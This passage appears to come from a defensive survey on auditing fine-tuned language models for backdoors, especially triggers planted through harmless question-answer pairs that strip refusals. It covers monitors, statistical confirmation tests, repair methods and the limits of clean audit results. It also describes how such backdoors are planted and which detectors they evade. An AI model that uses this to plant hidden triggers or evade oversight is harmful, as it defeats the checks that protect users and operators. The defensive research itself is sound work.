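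An opening of twelve tokens could set off an alarm if the backdoor is strong enough. Ten tokens with probabilities above 0.99 have a joint probability above 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the model must be very unlikely to deviate from the planted words. Repetition may not make the backdoor that strong. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 examples, 50 of them planted, so three passes would repeat the shared opening 150 times, far fewer than 3,000. But a common polite phrase needs less repetition than a malicious command, because the model already gives most of its words a high probability.

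The operator could shorten the window to five tokens, but this raises the false positive rate, and many of the extra alarms would come from legitimate templates. For example, if a company trains its chatbot to begin every answer with the same greeting, a short window will flag every answer.

Comparing the model with its base model would deal with some of these problems. CleanGen, which *ConfGuard* tested as a baseline, compares each token's probability with the one a clean second model gives it, and replaces the token if the difference is large. In the tests on Llama, it caught 71–94% of triggered requests, depending on the dataset, with false positive rates between 2% and 54%. Answers also took 2.4 times as long as they did without protection.

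The base model is a good second model for a fine-tuning service to use. After a harmful request, a cooperative opening should be much more probable in the backdoored model than in the base model, which would normally refuse. CleanGen would then replace that opening with the base model's first words, and the answer might continue as a refusal. There is no reported test of this on a benign-pair backdoor. The method would also replace the company's greeting, but the service could allow for that if it knew the greeting.

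### Monitors on internal activations

An operator who runs the model can also monitor its activations, as Zhong and Raghunathan's method does with directions taken from the weights. Another approach breaks each activation down into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

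Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. If feature $j$ is active only when the trigger is present, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever $h_j$ is above zero.

*LLM Forensics* looked for such features in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with backdoors that make them switch from English to French or German. It scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggers caught and equals 1 when there are no mistakes. At layer 15 of the larger model, features from three different parts of the network reached an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger.

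Most of these features did not control the behaviour. In one run with a perfect detector from the attention output, removing the trigger features did not reduce the switch to French. Strengthening them in texts without the trigger produced French at most 1% of the time. Features from the residual stream had much more influence. Removing them cut the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

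This would matter to an operator who switched off the feature behind the alarms and assumed that the backdoor was gone, but not to a monitor, which only has to recognise the trigger.

The main difficulty in monitoring is choosing which feature to watch. The autoencoders had tens of thousands of features, and the experimenters found the useful ones by comparing texts with and without the known trigger. When they trained autoencoders on data that never contained the trigger, the best features at layer 15 still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the best French feature at layer 26 reached only 0.17. Even in those runs, they needed triggered texts to identify the best features. An operator with no suspected trigger would have no way to tell which feature to watch.

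If a suspected trigger is a fixed string, searching requests for it is simpler than using a feature. A feature might be more useful if the trigger is a style or topic, which has no fixed wording. The backdoors in *LLM Forensics* are harmless in themselves and unrelated to refusals, so its results are at best indirect evidence about a backdoor planted with harmless question-answer pairs.

For such a backdoor, a monitor could instead check whether the model is about to answer a request that it internally represents as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still represented those requests as harmful. If the same is true after benign-pair training, the monitor could flag such requests without knowing the trigger or using a second model. It would fail if the trigger also stops the model from representing the request as harmful, as Li, Han and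 colleagues' measurements suggest it might.

### Ten triggered requests in a million

All these monitors have to find very few triggered requests in a great deal of ordinary traffic. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of which contain the trigger, and its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day it raises 9.5 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of requests with the trigger, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

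$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 9999.9} \approx 0.095\%$$

or about one in 1,050. At the 5% rate that BEAT's main tests used, there would be 50,000 false alarms a day. A service that refused every flagged request would turn away thousands of honest users to stop nine or ten attacks.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that a monitor's rate is this low, the operator would have to test it on about 300,000 clean requests, even if none of them set off an alarm.

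A second check can reduce the alarms to a number that a person can read. Suppose the service passes only the flagged requests to another check with the same two rates, and the errors of the two checks are independent. About 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, so one alarm in twelve is correct. The second check runs on only 1% of the traffic, so it can use much more computation per request than the first. For instance, it could use BEAT with several probes and more samples.

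The gain depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. If the second check wrongly confirms 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, 2,000 remain. Checks that use different evidence are less likely to share mistakes. BEAT followed by a filter on the answer should work well, because most ordinary requests that BEAT flags by mistake will have harmless answers. But the filter would also discard an alarm raised by a real trigger in a harmless question, so the operator should keep a record of BEAT's alarms.

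With that record, the operator can compare flagged requests to find phrases they share. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that appears in only ten requests that day, and the monitor flags nine of them along with 10,000 harmless requests. If the phrase had no effect, each of the ten would have a 1% chance of being flagged, and the probability of nine or more alarms would be about 10⁻¹⁷. Correcting for a million different phrases raises this to about 10⁻¹¹, so the phrase stands out clearly despite the false alarms.

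Innocent phrases and decoys can also cause repeated false alarms, so a phrase found this way is only a candidate trigger. The comparison needs several requests that use the same wording. If the trigger is a style, the requests may have no phrase in common, and if an attacker uses the trigger only once, there is no second alarm to compare with the first.

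## Confirming a suspected trigger and repairing the model

To confirm a suspected trigger, an auditor has to show that it makes the model answer harmful requests, that similar strings don't, and that the suspect fine-tuning caused the effect.

### The confirmation test

The auditor runs one set of harmful requests under several conditions:

1. Collect requests that played no part in the search for the candidate.
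2. Send each request to the suspect model alone, with the candidate, and with a comparison string in the same position.
3. Do the same with the base model or a clean control.
4. Have at least two judges score the answers, without telling them which condition each answer came from.

A suspected trigger has to be tested on new requests because a search also picks out strings that succeeded by chance. Suppose the search tries 24,000 ordinary strings on 20 requests each, and every string has a true success rate of 5%. About eight of them will succeed on six or more of the 20 requests by chance. On new requests, their success rate will drop back to about 5%, while a real trigger will keep most of its effect. Li and colleagues' pruning method, DeCNIP, starts with a search for triggers. They ran the search on 50 questions from one collection and tested the results on 712 requests from two others.

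The comparison string should be as long as the candidate and of the same kind, such as another rare string or another common phrase. It should not share words or meaning with the candidate, because it might then set off the backdoor too and make a real trigger look like a decoy. In the ToxScreen tests, the names of other politicians set off a backdoor planted with one politician's name.

Judges can disagree widely, as Kong and colleagues' two judges did. Li and colleagues count an answer only if one classifier marks it as unsafe and a second confirms that it carries out the request. An auditor should report each judge's figures separately and read the answers they disagree on.

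None of this takes long for a small model. Kong and colleagues needed about 18 minutes to generate answers to 120 triggered requests on one graphics card. At that rate, three conditions on each of two models would take less than two hours.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor uses 120 requests. The table shows how many the suspect model answers, and two possible results for the clean control.

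| Added to the request | Suspect model | Control, first case | Control, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 40 | 7 | 38 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Comparison string | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On the suspect model, the candidate trigger raises the success rate from 4.2% to 33.3%, an increase of 29.2 percentage points. The success rate is 28.3 points higher with the candidate trigger than with the comparison string.

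Each condition uses the same requests, so the auditor should use a paired test. McNemar's exact test ignores requests that have the same outcome in both conditions. Let $b$ be the number that the model answers only with the candidate, and $c$ the number that it answers only without it. If the candidate has no effect, each of these $b + c$ requests is equally likely to fall on either side. When $b$ is larger than $c$, the p-value is

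$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The auditor needs the outcome of every request in both conditions to calculate $b$ and $c$, because the totals of 40 and 5 don't determine them. If the 5 requests are all among the 40, then $b = 35$, $c = 0$ and $p \approx 6 \times 10^{-11}$. If none of them are, then $b = 40$, $c = 5$ and $p \approx 8 \times 10^{-8}$. Against the comparison string, the p-value lies between $10^{-10}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

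The overlap doesn't change the conclusion in this example, but it can when the difference is smaller. If the model answered 12 requests with the candidate and 5 without it, the p-value could range from 0.016 to 0.14, depending on the overlap. Kong and colleagues publish only totals, so readers can calculate such a range from their tables but not the exact p-value.

In the first case, the control answers 7 requests containing the candidate string, and the suspect model answers 40. The p-value is at most about $10^{-6}$, so the two models clearly respond differently to the string. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of requests. Two clean models can also differ by chance in training, so a service should train several controls if it can. If they all answer between 5 and 9 such requests, the suspect's 40 is good evidence of a backdoor.

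In the second case, the candidate trigger gets 35 more requests answered on the suspect model and 33 more on the control. The difference is two requests, or 1.7 percentage points, and the p-value is at least 0.5 however much the 40 and the 38 overlap. The string weakens refusals about as much in a model that never saw the suspect data, so it is probably a decoy, unless the base model already had the backdoor. The developer still has a weakness to fix, but has no grounds for accusing whoever supplied the data.

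A real benign-pair backdoor could fall between these cases. Kong and colleagues found that triggers like theirs can weaken refusals even in a model without the backdoor, though less than after the fine-tuning that plants it. So even if the control model answers some requests containing the candidate string, the string could still be a planted trigger. If the control answered 15 requests and the suspect model answered 40, the p-value would still be at most about 0.001.

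### Discard, retrain or repair

The simplest choice is to discard the model. If the backdoor is in an adapter, the user can delete the adapter and keep the base model.

A service that has the data and the base model can delete every pair that contains the trigger and train again from the base. This often takes less compute than a repair. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 500 examples in about 26 minutes on one graphics card. Deletion is less reliable if the trigger is a style, because the service will miss some of the planted pairs. Kong and colleagues found that the backdoor succeeded more often as the planted share rose from 1% to 10%, so deleting most of the pairs should weaken the backdoor but may not remove it. The service still needs to run the same confirmation test on the new model.

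Repair is useful when the training data is no longer available or retraining the model would be too expensive. Researchers have proposed several methods since 2025, but none of the tests described below included a benign-pair backdoor, only harmful-data backdoors or backdoors unrelated to refusals.

### Training the model to refuse again

Kong and colleagues' backdoor, planted with benign question-answer pairs, survived when refusal examples made up 10% of the same fine-tuning data. Even with DuoGuard's filter added, the backdoor succeeded on 67.5% of triggered requests on Llama-3-8B, 82.5% on Qwen-2.5-7B, 73.3% on GLM-4-9B and 83.3% on InternLM-3-8B.

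The likely reason is that the refusals followed requests without the trigger. They don't conflict with the planted pairs, so the model can learn to refuse when the trigger is absent and cooperate when it is present. Every pass over the data also repeats the planted pairs.

Later safety training doesn't include the planted pairs, so nothing reinforces the backdoor. But a backdoored model already refuses most harmful requests that lack the trigger, so it learns little from more examples of such refusals.

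Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested refusal training on Llama-3.1-8B with three harmful-data backdoors. It cut the attack success rate from 78% to 24% for one trigger, but only from 93% to 88% for another. Li and colleagues tested it on five models and four attacks, and the average success rate fell from 65.2% to 22.6%. The rate stayed above 50% on both Llama models but fell to 1–3% on Gemma and two Qwen models. Refusal training is therefore worth trying, but an auditor can't assume that it worked.

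### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues' own method gives the model something to unlearn. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, in the hope that the unknown one will go with it. The method has two steps:

1. Add the chosen trigger to 200 harmful requests and fine-tune the model to answer them. Include refusals of untriggered requests, so that the model keeps its refusals otherwise.
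2. Fine-tune the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain the same trigger.

Planting the second backdoor requires harmful answers, so this backdoor is safe to use only because the defender knows its trigger and removes it before release.

The method assumes that two backdoors with the same purpose use much the same parts of the model. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that a trigger $t$ makes to the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

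$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left[ h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x) \right]$$

In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8–1.0. For different types, such as an inserted string and a writing style, the similarity was still 0.6–0.8.

The table compares the method with others on Llama-3.1-8B. It gives the success rate with each unknown trigger and the lowest of the three scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4o marked out of 10.

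| Repair | Inserted string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Lowest MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.04 |
| Refusal training | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.32 |
| Setting the smallest half of the LoRA weights to zero | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.03 |
| Storing weights in 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.84 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.59 |
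| Second backdoor, planted and removed | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.19 |

CROW trains the activations of neighbouring layers to stay similar. BEEAR looks for a change in the activations that makes the model begin its response by agreeing, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. BEEAR therefore comes closest to targeting what a benign-pair backdoor does, but in one test the repaired model lost most of its ability.

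The second backdoor did not lower Llama's MT-Bench score. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss on any model, but Mistral's scores fell by 10–13% when they repaired the finished model. The method also removed three unknown backdoors at once, leaving success rates of at most 4% on three models. It failed when the planted backdoor had a different purpose from the unknown one. Removing a backdoor that made the model insult the user hardly affected another that made it answer harmful requests, so the defender has to guess the attacker's aim.

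These results come from single training runs and 99 test requests. Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, so the low rates mean the repaired models refused nearly all the test requests. MT-Bench wouldn't show whether they also refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Iwahana and colleagues optimised a string to break the model's refusals without planting it in the model. The activation changes from the two planted triggers were more similar to each other than to those from this string, even when all three produced answers with nearly the same meaning. Kong and colleagues' benign-pair triggers also have some effect on clean models, so they may work partly as such strings do, and removing an ordinary planted backdoor may affect them less.

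### Unlearning that carries over to other triggers

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how far the effect of removing one backdoor spreads to others. They used six models from three families and four pairs of backdoors, which switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, added one of two fixed sentences, or changed the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

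To remove a backdoor, researchers trained the model on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the text after it unchanged. The model learned to ignore the trigger in 20 training steps of about 4 million tokens each.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two case backdoors also suppressed the French one. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so forgetting alone does not explain the suppression. But the fixed-sentence backdoors survived nearly every removal aimed at another class. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

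To explain the pattern, they measured how far each removal $i$ moved the activations of every component $\ell$ on average, written $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$, and compared two removals by

$$\text{CASD}_{ij} = \sum_\ell \left| \bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)} \right|$$

A small value means the two removals change the same components by similar amounts. The researchers found that removals with similar profiles were the ones that could suppress each other's backdoors. They also report no substantial harm to general performance.

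None of the eight backdoors affected refusals. A benign-pair backdoor that fixes the opening of an answer partly resembles the fixed-sentence backdoors, the class that resisted removal. But the comparison is limited because the benign-pair backdoor also changes how the model treats harmful requests.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, also add something to the model and remove it, but they use clean auxiliary data. They first train the model on this data along with ordinary examples. In the simplest version, they then reverse the training on the auxiliary part by minimising

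$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} - L_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

The minus sign makes the model worse at the auxiliary data, while the first term protects its normal behaviour. This method removed the backdoors but also destroyed watermarks, which are hidden signatures that prove who owns a model. Their final version rotates embeddings instead, to keep the watermarks. They report an attack success rate of about 1% and about 99% accuracy on clean inputs. Their examples of planted answers are hateful statements and false news, so the results are limited evidence about lost refusals.

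### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network or sets their weights to zero. It can repair a model if the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's ordinary abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their ToxScreen models with five ways of choosing what to remove, at pruning levels of 10%, 50% and 90%. They measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where random guessing scores about 25%.

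For backdoors that remove refusals, the average success rate before pruning was about 21%. Removing half the attention heads lowered it to about 10%, and removing half the MLP layers, which process each token separately, lowered it to about 7%. MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 43–45%, a loss of around two fifths of the models' margin over guessing. Removing half of all individual weights cut the success rate to about 2%, but accuracy fell to about 30%, which is close to guessing.

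Pruning worked less well on backdoors that make answers negative. At the 50% level, the success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of accuracy. At 90%, the success rate rose to 61–81% while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor is spread through the model at least as widely as the model's general abilities. The judge may also have scored some of the broken output as negative.

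DeCNIP is much more selective. It searches for strings that make the model answer harmful requests, then compares each neuron's average activation on those triggered requests, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on normal ones, $A_{\text{norm}}$. Where both are positive, it selects a neuron if

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}} > \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}} > \lambda$$

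In some layers, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by more than $\eta$. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a small factor, which the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. Very low values badly damaged the models' abilities, and high values let the backdoor return.

Li and colleagues changed only about 0.1% of the neurons. Across five models and four attacks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9% with the strings the search found, and to 2.5% with the original triggers. Llama-2-7B had the highest average with the original triggers, at 10.5%. The repaired models often kept more than 97% of their scores for conversation, coding and following instructions.

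The search mostly found gibberish strings unrelated to the planted triggers. An auditor can't base a finding on such a string, but may not need the real trigger to repair the model. The experiment was easier than an audit, though, because the search kept strings that reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which an auditor wouldn't know.

### Retraining with remapped triggers

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repairs the training process instead of the finished model. The defender adds a known trigger to 20–30% of a suspect dataset and gives those examples new labels. In a sentiment task where 0 means negative and 1 means positive, the new labels are 2 and 3. After training, the defender adds the same trigger to every request and reads 2 as negative and 3 as positive. The attacker's trigger is still associated with label 0, but the defender's trigger makes the model choose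 between 2 and 3.

In tests on three classification datasets with two models, attack success rates fell from above 90% to between 0% and 19.7%. Accuracy fell by at most about three points and sometimes rose. For tasks with written answers, the method adds a fixed prefix to the answer instead of changing a label. On math problems, the attack success rate fell from 85–94% to below 1%, while the change in accuracy ranged from −2.5 to +3.5 points.

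The main tests included no backdoors that remove refusals, and remapping seems unlikely to stop them. A backdoor planted with benign pairs has no wrong label to avoid, and adding a new prefix to a harmful answer doesn't make it harmless. The method also works only while every request carries the defender's trigger, so someone who downloads the model and runs it without that trigger has no protection.

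### Testing the repaired model

The auditor should repeat the confirmation test on the repaired model, using requests that were not used in the repair. A low success rate with the known trigger shows that this string no longer works in this position, but the model may still respond to variants of the trigger.

Li and colleagues split or shortened three triggers and added each altered version to 50 harmful requests, using models that had not been repaired. On Llama-2-7B, the altered versions succeeded on 30–70% of requests, compared with 66–70% for the originals. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they succeeded on 6–60%. A repair that taught the model to ignore only the exact trigger could leave many of these versions working. Position can also matter. On Llama-2-7B, one trigger succeeded on 66% of requests at the start of the prompt and 18% at the end. The retest should therefore include parts of the trigger,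 related words and several positions.

A model can still respond to the trigger internally after it has started to refuse triggered requests. When Li and colleagues examined activations after pruning, those for triggered requests still differed from those for other harmful requests in the middle layers, and the two converged only near the final layers. Further fine-tuning might cause that difference to affect the model's behaviour again, so the auditor should repeat the test after any further training.

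After repairing a model with a benign-pair backdoor, the auditor should also check whether the trigger still makes answers to harmless questions begin similarly. Most of these repairs only teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so the trigger could still have this effect. If it does, the auditor should treat the repair as incomplete, even if the model refuses every triggered harmful request in the test.

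The model may contain a second backdoor with an unrelated trigger, so the auditor also needs to search again. Ability tests should include harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how to store household poisons safely, because a model that refuses everything would pass every test for harmful answers.

A service can also test the repair method by planting its own benign-pair backdoor in a copy of the base model, applying the same repair without using its knowledge of the trigger, and checking whether the trigger still works. If it does, the service has little reason to trust the repair on the suspect model and should retrain from the base.

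## How much a clean result proves

If every test comes back clean, the model may have no backdoor, or it may have one that the tests couldn't find. A clean result is good evidence against a backdoor only if the tests would probably have found one if it existed.

### Zero findings in n trials

Suppose an auditor sends a model $n$ random requests and none of them sets off a backdoor. If each request has a probability $p$ of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of seeing nothing is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing is

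$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 requests without a finding, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

But this is the rate for requests like those in the test. If $q$ is the share of such requests that contain the trigger, and $s$ is the rate at which the trigger works, the test limits only the product:

$$q \times s \le \frac{3}{n}$$

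If none of the requests could contain the trigger, $q$ is zero and $s$ can be 100%, however large $n$ is. An attacker puts the trigger in every request instead of choosing requests at random, so his success rate is $s$.

An auditor would need to test about 6 × 10¹⁵ random strings to have a 95% chance of hitting a particular three-token trigger. At a million requests a second, that would take about 200 years.

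For example, Hasan and Hossain ran a comparison test that repeated each message without feeding back the answers, and five of their six backdoored models never showed the backdoor in 200 replies. The formula would put the rate for such messages below 1.5%. That may well be correct, even though all five models had a backdoor.

The sixth model, Mistral, showed its backdoor in ten replies, all to the same message, so the replies were not independent. If repeating a message adds almost no information, the test amounts to 20 trials, one for each message, and the upper limit when no reply shows a backdoor is about 14% rather than 1.5%.

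The bound is more useful for estimating how often honest users will set off a backdoor by accident. If the 3,000 requests are a random sample of a service's traffic, fewer than about one request in 1,000 sets it off. In a service with a million requests a day, that could still be up to about 1,000 requests daily.

A list of candidate triggers has a similar limit. Lelle tested adapters with 21 phrases and included the planted trigger to check that the detector could respond to it. In what Lelle calls a narrow backdoor, only one phrase has much effect. An auditor whose list lacked that phrase would see a clean result.

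A clean model also doesn't prove that the data was clean. One of Lelle's adapters was trained on a file with five poisoned examples, and its test results matched those of a clean adapter, with a highest success rate of 2%. The result was correct, because five examples were too few to create a working backdoor. With 25 examples, the most effective phrase worked every time. A buyer who trains a trial model on part of a file and tests it could therefore get a clean result, then plant a backdoor by training on the whole file.

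### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

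Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $A$ a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\big|$$

is negligibly small for every test $A$ that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means every test that stays practical as the model grows. Such a test flags backdoored classifiers no more often than clean ones, so a clean result from it is worthless.

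If a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature and overrides the classifier's normal output if the signature is valid. Anyone can verify such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might notice the added component, but without the key they still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

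A stronger result covers testers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Honest training draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data, but draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. A tester would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard to tell the two distributions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of one-layer network, based on the difficulty of finding a planted clique in a random graph.

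The theorem rules out a detector that works on every model, but it doesn't show that backdoors planted with poisoned data are undetectable. In both constructions, the attacker trains or modifies the model. Someone who only supplies question-answer pairs to a fine-tuning service can't add a signature check or choose the service's random numbers. The stronger result also hasn't been proved for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

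Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data "likely fail to be undetectable", because spectral methods can find the poisoned examples. This expectation isn't a proof, and a spectral method that He and colleagues tested on text missed at least half of the poisoned examples.

The theorem matters most to someone who downloads a model, because the uploader had full control of the weights. Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it. An auditor who tried to fine-tune such a model would, however, notice that training had no effect.

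### Later replies and extensions

The most direct reply is *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026). It considers a rule $V$ that decides whether an input contains a trigger, and asks whether an attacker can plant a rule that a defender can't reconstruct. The attacker can't if the rule enters training only through the answers to poisoned examples.

The proof treats the attack as a way of learning $V$. Let $S$ be the attacker's labelled examples, and let $B$ be 1 if the trained model shows the backdoor on an input $x$. Then

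$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x), \qquad \Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs on which it appears. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own model can't learn it either.

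Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a sequence of numbers, the attackers' models followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule used a secret key that gradient-based training can't learn, both kinds of model stayed at about 50%, which is chance, even with 10,000 triggered examples.

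The result is about reconstructing a rule from known examples, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. To reconstruct the rule, the defender needs a representative set of triggered inputs, but an auditor whose tests all came back clean has none.

Kaneko's theorem also applies only partly to a benign-pair backdoor. It requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. The shared opening after harmless questions meets this condition, but the loss of refusals on harmful questions does not, because the planted data contained no harmful questions.

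Other work has extended what attackers can do. According to Kaneko's survey, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights in 2024. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (May 2026) aims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026) concerns secrets hidden in the weights. None of this work gives the same power to someone who supplies training data, so a service that does its own training is in a better position than one that downloads a model.

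### What the detectors were tested on

For backdoors planted through data, how much a clean result proves depends in practice on how closely the detector's test cases resemble the backdoor an auditor fears. The first two rows of the table show backdoors planted without harmful answers, and the other rows show backdoors used to test detectors. B stands for billion parameters.

| Work | Training answers | Target | Trigger | Model size | Access assumed |
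|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues (benign-pair) | Harmless | Varied, with a shared opening | Artificial string | 7–9B | Not a detector test |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* (benign-label) | Harmless | Fixed agreement | Arbitrary token | 1B, 8B, GPT-3.5 | Not a detector test |
| GradSentry | Harmful (malicious link) | Fixed | Words, sentence, style | 6–9B | Data, original model |
| Hughes and colleagues, refusal backdoors | Harmful | Varied | Word, phrase, related names, style | 1–70B | Weights |
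| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Harmful (hostile sentence, flawed code) | Fixed for the sentence, varied for code | Fixed strings | 270 million–14B | Weights |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues, refusal backdoor | Harmful | Varied | Rare word | 4B | Weights, base model |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues, whale backdoors | Harmless | Varied, with a fixed subject | String or topic | 4B | Weights, base model |
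| *Probe before You Talk* | Harmful | Varied | Word, phrase, long passage | 7–8B, GPT-3.5 | Answers |
| *ConfGuard* | Harmful (malicious command) | Fixed | Words, sentence structure, style | 7–8B | Token probabilities |

No detector in the table was tested on a benign-pair backdoor that removes refusals, and as of October 2026 no such test appears to have been published. Kong and colleagues didn't run a detector designed to find backdoors. Rachapudi and colleagues cite Kong's attack, but the planted answers in their own examples are harmful.

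A partial exception is *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which reports that data poisoning can survive defences applied to the data. One of its datasets is meant to plant a conditional backdoor through short, ordinary question-answer pairs on topics such as unit conversion and synonyms. But that backdoor concerns a former US president and Catholicism, not refusals.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that detectors that work on difficult backdoors often fail on easier or merely different ones. In its experiments on image classifiers, a simple attack with a visible patch still worked 93.8% of the time against one defence. Only about 58% of the defences reviewed had been tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

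It also matters who runs the tests. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a jailbreak backdoor that got past all seven defences they tried. They developed the attack themselves, so an independent team should repeat the tests on other models as well, using settings that the defences' own developers consider suitable. Repeating the tests could also settle the attack's average success rate, which the paper gives as 93.9% in one place and 96.5% in another.

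An unknown miss rate limits what an auditor can conclude. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a backdoor before the test, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false positive rate. After a clean result, the probability is

$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the prior probability of a backdoor, $\pi$, is 10% and the test's false positive rate, $f$, is 5%. If the test misses 30% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor to 3.4%. If it misses 90%, the probability only falls to 9.5%. A detector could miss 30% of backdoors planted with harmful data and 90% of those planted with benign pairs, but nobody has measured the miss rate for benign pairs.

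### Combining tests

If three tests each miss 30% of backdoors and their misses are independent, all three miss

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 2.7\%$$

With the same starting probability of 10%, three clean results would lower the probability of a backdoor to about 0.35%. Using three tests also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of clean models, about 14% of clean models will fail at least one.

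Misses are not independent if the tests share a weakness. Suppose 20% of backdoors are of a kind that none of the three tests can detect, and each test misses 12.5% of the others. Each test still misses 30% overall, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But all three now miss

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^3 \approx 20.2\%$$

which is over seven times as many as before. The probability of a backdoor after three clean results is about 2.5%. Adding more tests with the same weakness can never bring the combined miss rate below 20%.

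Petrowitsch and colleagues found a shared weakness of this kind when they tested two evasions. Models trained to evade comparisons of output probabilities also evaded comparisons of activations, but the weight comparison was mostly unaffected. The other evasion defeated only the weight comparison, so a weight comparison should be paired with one of the other two.

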